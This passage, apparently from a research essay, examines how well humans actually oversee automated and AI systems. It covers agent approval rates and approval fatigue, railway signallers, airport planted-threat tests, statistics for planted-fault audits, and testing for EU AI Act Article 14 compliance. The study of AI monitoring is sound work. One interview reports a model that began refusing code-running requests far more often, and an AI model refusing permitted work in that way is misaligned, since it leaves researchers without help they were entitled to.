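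That may be right, but the rise from 5% to 9% does not prove that experienced users supervise more closely. A new user can reject a bad step when the agent asks for approval, instead of interrupting. Once the agent stops asking, interrupting is the only way to correct it before the turn ends. If experienced users also set longer tasks, they have more time to interrupt in each turn. To find out whether people correct agents more or less as they gain experience, researchers would have to count rejected requests and interruptions together.

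Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users thus often interrupt for convenience rather than because they have caught a mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from reading the conversations to check these classifications.

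Experienced users may also differ from beginners in ways unrelated to experience. The comparison covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and the analysis appeared in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number.

The records do show that the farm-advice trial studied a common situation. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). The published figures do not show how often users took the approach it preferred. Anthropic also found, in about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, that people mostly decided what to build while the agent decided how. The analysts in the trial likewise left most of the method to the agent, so that part of the result doesn't look like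 a product of the trial's artificial setting.

### Why an approval rate is not enough

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's requests. This could mean that the requests are nearly always sound, or that users have stopped reading them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people no longer pay close attention to what they approve. Approving a step takes one keystroke, while checking it can mean remembering what the agent has done, understanding what it plans to do next and working out what could go wrong. Users also want the job finished, which gives them another reason to approve. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and did not measure the effect, but Anthropic also says that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests.

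The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully an overseer reviews requests. Three overseers could each receive 1,000 requests and approve 930, even if only the first read them carefully and the other two each rejected 70 roughly at random, perhaps when a request interrupted them at a bad moment.

| | Faulty requests | Faulty requests rejected | Sound requests rejected | Faulty requests approved |
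|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful overseer, error-prone agent | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Inattentive overseer, error-prone agent | 70 | 5 | 65 | 65 |
| Inattentive overseer, reliable agent | 10 | 1 | 69 | 9 |

All three overseers have an approval rate of 93%, but the careful one catches 86% of the faults and the other two catch about 7% and 10%. Counting the faults that get through doesn't identify the careful overseer either, because the inattentive one with the reliable agent lets through slightly fewer.

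The general formula shows what is missing:

approval rate = 1 − *p* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

Here *p* is the share of requests that are faulty, *h* is the share of faulty requests that the overseer rejects, and *f* is the share of sound requests that the overseer rejects. Oversight depends on *h*, but we can't calculate *h* from the approval rate without also knowing *p* and *f*.

A trend over time has the same problem. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic staff per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. If the agent needed less correction, fewer interventions were appropriate. But the staff could also have become less attentive over the same period, and the agent's improvement would have masked this.

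Claude Code's Plan Mode is meant to reduce the number of requests by letting the user review, edit and approve a whole plan before the agent starts. Reviewing one plan carefully might well be better than approving 40 requests carelessly. But the approval rate would be no better a measure of attention, and Plan Mode relies on the agent following the plan, which some of the developers were already assuming it would do.

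### What a direct comparison would need

Nobody has yet tested how well the same people catch an agent's mistakes both in a trial and at work. The farm-advice trial used qualified analysts but contained no mistakes for them to find, and nobody has counted the mistakes in the records of ordinary use.

A direct comparison would start with analysts who already use an agent in their jobs. In a trial session, they would review work in which researchers had planted faults, such as a calculation that drops farms with missing records. Over the following months, they would encounter planted faults of the same kind and difficulty in their normal work, and someone would remove them before they could harm a client. Half the analysts should do the two parts in the opposite order, since finding a fault in the trial might make them more alert at work.

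The researchers would have to choose the faults in advance. If they used mistakes the analysts had already missed at work, the analysts would probably do better the second time, for the same reason that Soh's radiologists did. A second expert should confirm that each fault is real, given the flawed reference in the biology laboratory. The researchers would also need to vary how often faults appear. If they compared an hour-long trial containing two faults with a month of work containing two, they could not separate the effect of the setting from the effect of rarity, as in Evans's comparison of the clinic and the laboratory.

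Such a study would need about 95 faults in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between analysts catching 60% of faults in the trial and 40% at work, provided that each fault counts as an independent test. Fifty analysts would be enough if each faced two faults per setting. Two faults per person would be far too few to identify the careful analysts, though, because someone who catches 60% of faults will catch both only 36% of the time.

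Researchers could not plant faults in choices that have no right answer. They would have to set the agent's preferences at random in real projects and see whether analysts followed them as often as they did for the imaginary cooperative. Both options would be defensible, but a real client would be paying for advice that was partly random and should be able to refuse.

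## Checking overseers at work and adjusting laboratory figures

Researchers can check whether a laboratory result holds in a job by watching overseers at work, slipping known errors into their cases to see whether they catch them, or recalculating the laboratory figure for the people who actually do the job. In one study, for example, researchers watched British railway signallers at work.

### Railway signallers and their software

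Laboratory studies, many using a simulated pasteurisation plant, have found that people use automation only as far as they trust it, and that trust depends mainly on how reliable and competent the machine is. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) examined whether this was true of signallers who oversee Automated Route Setting (ARS), software that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Participants in laboratory studies can usually only switch the automation on or off, whereas signallers mostly leave ARS running and step in briefly, by blocking it from a stretch of track or setting a route before it does. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

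A researcher sat near each signaller from 4.30 to 6 p.m. and noted every five seconds what he was doing, making 1,080 notes per session. There were 24 sessions with 21 signallers, all men who had used ARS for at least five years. The researcher recorded an intervention only if the signaller pressed the button on his trackerball or used the ARS keyboard. Moving the cursor without pressing anything counted as monitoring.

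| Activity | Average share of the session | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16% to 73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% to 19% |
| Planning, such as checking the timetable | 11% | 3% to 23% |
| Telephone calls and talk about the trains | 8% | 0.4% to 21% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4% to 66% |

Each signaller then rated 19 statements on a five-point scale, including "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS". Balfe and colleagues classed each signaller as low, medium or high on each activity relative to the others they had observed at the same workstation, who had handled nearly identical traffic.

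The results only partly reproduced the laboratory findings. As expected, signallers who intervened little said they trusted ARS more than those who intervened often. But the groups differed most clearly in how well they said they understood the software. They differed on two of the three statements about understanding, and on only one of the six about reliability and competence. Trust was also unrelated to how much time signallers spent monitoring, although the researchers had expected distrustful signallers to watch more closely.

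The study by Balfe and colleagues is too small to support their suggestion that trust in real automation may be fundamentally different from trust in a laboratory machine. It compared eight people in a low-intervention group with five in a high-intervention group. The researchers made 57 comparisons, covering 19 statements for each of three activities, and found nine significant differences, where about three would be expected by chance.

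A simpler explanation for why reliability mattered less is that all the signallers had the same software, so its reliability could hardly explain why some intervened more than others. A laboratory experimenter can give one group a reliable machine and another group an unreliable one. If ARS began sending trains to the wrong platform every hour, the signallers who understood it best would presumably intervene often. The laboratory and railway findings could both be right, because they concern different comparisons.

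The study also can't show who was the better overseer. Nobody judged whether each intervention was necessary, or counted the times a signaller should have stepped in but didn't. A signaller who rarely intervened might understand ARS well enough to leave it alone, or might be missing its mistakes. The amount of intervention was also an inconsistent measure, as one signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, though everything ran smoothly on both. Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that observation documents what people do but not why.

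### False bombs in real luggage

A planted test is a known error or threat inserted into an overseer's real work. It provides a list of what the person should have caught, which the railway study lacked. Airports have used planted tests for years on the security officers who look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. These officers do not check an AI's output, but the same method could test people who do.

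The system, called threat image projection, adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener looks at the image again without it; otherwise, someone searches the bag. The system records every hit and miss.

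Airports also run covert tests, in which an auditor tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of test at one European airport over four years. The data covered 1,199,838 planted images seen by 728 screeners, and 1,184 covert tests with items hidden in cabin luggage.

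Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower hit rate than for planted images. But those who did better on planted images also did better in covert tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would take a screener from 79% to about 85%. Planted images therefore had relative validity, for comparing screeners, but not absolute validity, for estimating their hit rate in covert tests. An earlier study of the same question found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another, so results from one airport may not hold at other airports.

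The 79% also isn't the share of real smugglers whom screeners would catch, because the airport's staff chose the test items and how well to hide them. The odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest, so an airport could change its covert-test score just by changing the mix of easy and hard tests.

### How many tests does one person need?

Miglioretti's comparison of radiologists was limited by having only about 26 cancers per radiologist in three years. The average screener at the airport Buser studied saw far more planted images, 345 in six months, but even that is barely enough to judge an individual.

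Buser and colleagues measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from luck. They split each screener's planted images into two halves and correlated the scores. A standard formula then predicts how reliability grows with the number of tests. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

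*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first six months, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7. An airport that wanted 0.9 would need about 360 images (*k* ≈ 3.9). Textbooks recommend at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and 0.8 or preferably 0.9 when the score has consequences for the person.

| Reliability wanted | Images needed, first six months | Screeners who saw too few | Images needed, last six months | Screeners who saw too few |
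|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

The number rose because hit rates rose. When nearly all screeners catch nearly every threat image, the remaining differences between their scores are mostly due to luck. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already advised airports to pool a large amount of data and use a large, representative library of images before judging any individual screener.

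Covert tests are far too rare to judge individual screeners, with only about two and a half per screener over the four years. But 1,184 tests are enough to estimate the screeners' average detection rate to within two or three percentage points. An airport could sensibly use planted images to rank its screeners, and covert tests to estimate how far scores on planted images overstate the group's detection rate for real objects.

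### Why planted scores are too high

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport and judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such faults appeared in 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of planted images on average, but the researchers expect them to catch a smaller share of real threats.

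Familiarity with the images may also raise scores. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, each of the two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures but only about 250 objects, each shown from four angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether hit rates rose because screeners had improved or because they had come to know the pictures.

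Planting threats also makes them more common. At this airport 2.9% of bags contained a planted threat, far more than the share with a real bomb. Airports do this deliberately, because people miss more of what they rarely see, as the radiologists in Evans's study apparently did. But the higher frequency makes the score hard to apply to other jobs. If an airport plants images every day, frequent threats are part of the screener's ordinary work, and the score measures performance at that work. A bank that planted faulty recommendations for one week and then stopped would learn only how its loan officers behave when faults are common.

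Immediate feedback has a similar effect. Screeners learn within seconds whether they caught a planted threat, while the loan officer may never hear about a mistake. Feedback may improve security by keeping screeners motivated, but their hit rate is then a poor guide to how people without feedback perform. According to Buser and colleagues, feedback can also mislead screeners who see threats only as projections, because they may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image.

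Finally, the system at this airport did not record a usable false-alarm rate, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. The system counted rejected bags, but many of those contained at most a minor item, such as a large bottle of shampoo.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a bank plants 100 faulty recommendations and its loan officers catch them all. The true miss rate need not be zero. If it is *m*, and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* tests is

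(1 − *m*)ⁿ

With *m* at 3% and *n* at 100, this comes to just under 5%. A bank that wants 95% confidence can therefore rule out miss rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. The highest miss rate it can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in the 100 would raise the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

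The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. If one loan officer in 20 checks nothing and the rest catch every fault, the workforce's true miss rate is 5%. But if the bank tests ten randomly chosen officers ten times each, there is a 60% chance that it picks no non-checkers and all 100 tests find no misses. Testing 100 officers once each would give that result less than 1% of the time. Repeating one kind of fault also makes the tests less independent, since an officer who can spot a missing income figure may pass that test every time and still overlook a wrong address.

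Keeping planted faults as rare as real ones makes it harder to collect enough tests. An officer who reviews 40 applications a day and meets a planted fault in one of every 1,000 would take about ten years to complete 100 tests. Fifty officers could complete them in 50 working days, but each would meet only two faults. A practical scheme therefore has to either plant faults more often than they occur in real work or assess only the group as a whole.

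### Recalculating a result for a different workforce

If a bank can't test its own staff, it may try to adjust a figure from somebody else's experiment. The usual method is reweighting, which takes the result for each kind of person and averages these results according to how common each kind is in the field:

field estimate = sum over groups of (share of the group in the field × result for the group in the experiment)

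Suppose that novices in an experiment catch 40% of a machine's errors and experts catch 70%. If 80% of participants are novices, the overall catch rate is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46%. Reweighting the same results for a workforce with only 20% novices gives an estimate of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 70 = 64%, which is 18 points higher.

The adjustment makes the estimate less precise. If the experiment had 80 novices and 20 experts, and the adjustment gives the experts four-fifths of the weight, the new estimate is about as precise as one from 31 people whose mix of novices and experts needed no adjustment.

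Reweighting also assumes that an expert in the experiment behaves like an expert at work. It can only give more weight to people who took part. If every participant worked alone with nothing to lose, the bank has no data on people with a colleague beside them or a job at risk. To adjust for teams, an experimenter would have to put some participants in teams. In List's breakdown of the gap between laboratory and field, reweighting addresses the part due to people but not the parts due to environment and awareness.

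Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested how well such adjustments work. They used two projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same psychology experiments, totalling 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they used the result from one and only the participants' characteristics, such as age, sex, education, income and politics, from the other. They then predicted the second site's result and compared the prediction with the actual result.

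Even after adjustment, the true result fell outside the predicted range too often, although the laboratories had tried to follow identical procedures, which should have made prediction easy. An earlier analysis of welfare-to-work programmes, cited by Jin and colleagues, found that differences in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the disagreement between sites. A bank that reweights by age and experience will probably remove only a small part of the gap.

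Jin and colleagues' results don't provide a full correction, but they could help researchers decide how wide a margin of error to allow. The unexplained difference between two sites was often no larger than the difference in their participants' recorded characteristics, when both were put on a suitable common scale. Jin and colleagues limit this to sites that try to do the same thing and differ in many small, accidental ways. They say it may fail when one site has students and the other has middle-aged people, and moving from students to working overseers looks like a bigger change.

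### Direction and size

Methodologists in political science treat the direction of an effect and its size as separate questions. To predict the size of an effect somewhere else, a researcher must account for everything that makes it larger or smaller there, while predicting its direction requires much less. The distinction is close to the one between absolute and relative validity, but it comes with a procedure in which the experimenter deliberately varies the people, the treatment, the measure of success and the setting, then tests in how many of these variations the effect has the expected sign.

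For example, researchers might test a new warning screen on students and loan officers, alone and in pairs, with frequent faults and with rare ones. If the screen helped in every combination, a bank would have good reason to expect it to help in its own offices, but wouldn't know by how much. Some other difference in those offices could still reverse the effect.

Reweighting can also show that a change that helps in the laboratory would do harm in the workplace. Suppose the screen helps novices catch 20 more errors in 100 but distracts experts, who catch 10 fewer. In the experiment, where 80% of participants are novices, it raises the average detection rate by 14 percentage points. In the workforce, where only 20% are novices, it lowers the average by 4 points. Something like this may have happened with Skitka and Mosier's lesson on automation bias, which helped students but not professional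 crews. An experimenter who had included both groups from the start would have known not to promise an improvement.

### Checklists and tests under the AI Act

These methods bear on how to decide whether an organisation complies with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button or that someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure how many bad outputs the overseers notice and correctly override.

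A checklist takes little effort, and it works for the stop button because an auditor can see whether there is one. It works badly for awareness of automation bias, because the crews that the lesson on it failed to help would still have passed. Overseers' understanding of the system is also hard to check. An auditor could give them a questionnaire like the one for the signallers, but people's belief that they understand a system doesn't prove that they do. An auditor who counted overrides instead might reach the opposite conclusion, because the signallers who claimed the best understanding intervened least.

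Tests measure performance directly, but Langer and colleagues point out that testing requires skilled researchers, often several studies, and perhaps a repeat whenever the software or staff change. Small firms may not be able to afford this. Some requirements also have no agreed right answer. A researcher can plant a loan recommendation with a wrong income figure, but planting an unfair recommendation that everybody agrees an overseer should reject is much harder, because fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest combining tests with the checklist, for example by testing where the checklist gives no clear result.

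Article 14 also sets no maximum miss rate. If a regulator chose 5%, an organisation would need 59 independent tests with no misses to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. Few professionals in any experiment so far came near that standard. Without a set limit, an organisation can describe whatever it already does as effective oversight, a danger that Langer and colleagues also see.

A compliance test also needs to record what overseers do with correct outputs, not just how many errors they catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, including harm that the overseer causes. If an AI gets 100 of 10,000 cases wrong, an overseer who corrects 60 of these but also reverses 1% of the 9,900 correct ones adds 99 new errors. The total rises from 100 mistakes to 139. That could still be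 an improvement if the corrected errors were much more serious than the new ones, but a test in the style of threat image projection would miss the new errors because it scores only the planted faults.

Documentation can reveal some faults without an experiment. Gaube and colleagues drew up a template in which an organisation describes the task, the AI, the overseers, their authority and the steps by which they intervene. When they applied it to a hiring system, they noticed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. Cymek measured this kind of loafing in pairs of students, but the template could not show how often either person in the hiring system failed to check.

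The same problem affects the one case in which Article 14 requires two overseers. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification matters because a second person who merely confirms the first one's decision adds little protection. An auditor using a checklist would find two signatures whether or not the checks were separate. An auditor who planted false matches could compare how often both people missed the same one with how often each missed one alone.

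### Why results on AI age quickly

If an organisation passes a test this year, the result may not describe its oversight next year. Munger discusses this general problem in *Knowledge Decays* as one of temporal validity, or whether a finding still holds as the world changes. AI makes the problem worse. In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run experiments on how much access to a language model improves human performance in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and law (*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, 2026).

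An automated system can change during a study, so the first and last participants in a three-month study may be using different systems under the same name. One interviewee had planned an experiment around a model that would run code and install software. By the time of the interview, the model with that name had begun to refuse such requests much more often, and the earlier version was no longer available.

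The people change as well. Someone who has never used a language model may gain little from it at first and much more after six months of practice. The comparison group also changes. A few years ago, a group without AI could use the internet, but so much everyday software now includes AI tools that it is hard to say what working without AI means, and participants can easily break the rules and use a chatbot.

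Researchers can rerun a computer benchmark on a new model within hours of its release, but rerunning an experiment on people requires recruiting new participants. One interviewee described reviewers who ask why a study did not include some other model, as though that were a small addition. Another said that safety decisions often depend on how well people will use a model a few years after its release, while the study measures how well they use it today.

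These experts studied how much AI helps people, not how well people catch its mistakes, and all but one worked outside AI companies. Their reasons still apply to oversight, and so does another. As models improve, their errors become rarer and may become harder to see, so an overseer who caught 70% of an old model's errors could catch a smaller share of a new model's while being just as careful.

Paskov and colleagues report several remedies. Developers could keep a fixed version of a model available for the length of a study, and researchers could measure participants' experience with AI and state exactly what the comparison group was able to use. A fixed version makes the experiment cleaner, but few people may still be using that version when the results appear.

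One interviewee proposed studying staggered releases, since companies often give a new tool to some users before others because they can't serve everybody at once. If the order is unrelated to users' ability or enthusiasm, researchers can compare those who have the tool with those still waiting, somewhat as De-Arteaga and colleagues used an accidental fault in a risk score. For example, a bank that introduced a new loan assistant branch by branch could plant the same faults in every branch and learn how the assistant affects its officers' checking while the assistant is still current.

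Planting faults continuously, as airports do, would avoid relying on an old result, but it would work only if somebody kept the faults up to date. Overseers who have seen the same examples for two years may recognise them, as the screeners perhaps did. A library built from an old model's mistakes would also test whether staff can catch errors that the new model no longer makes.
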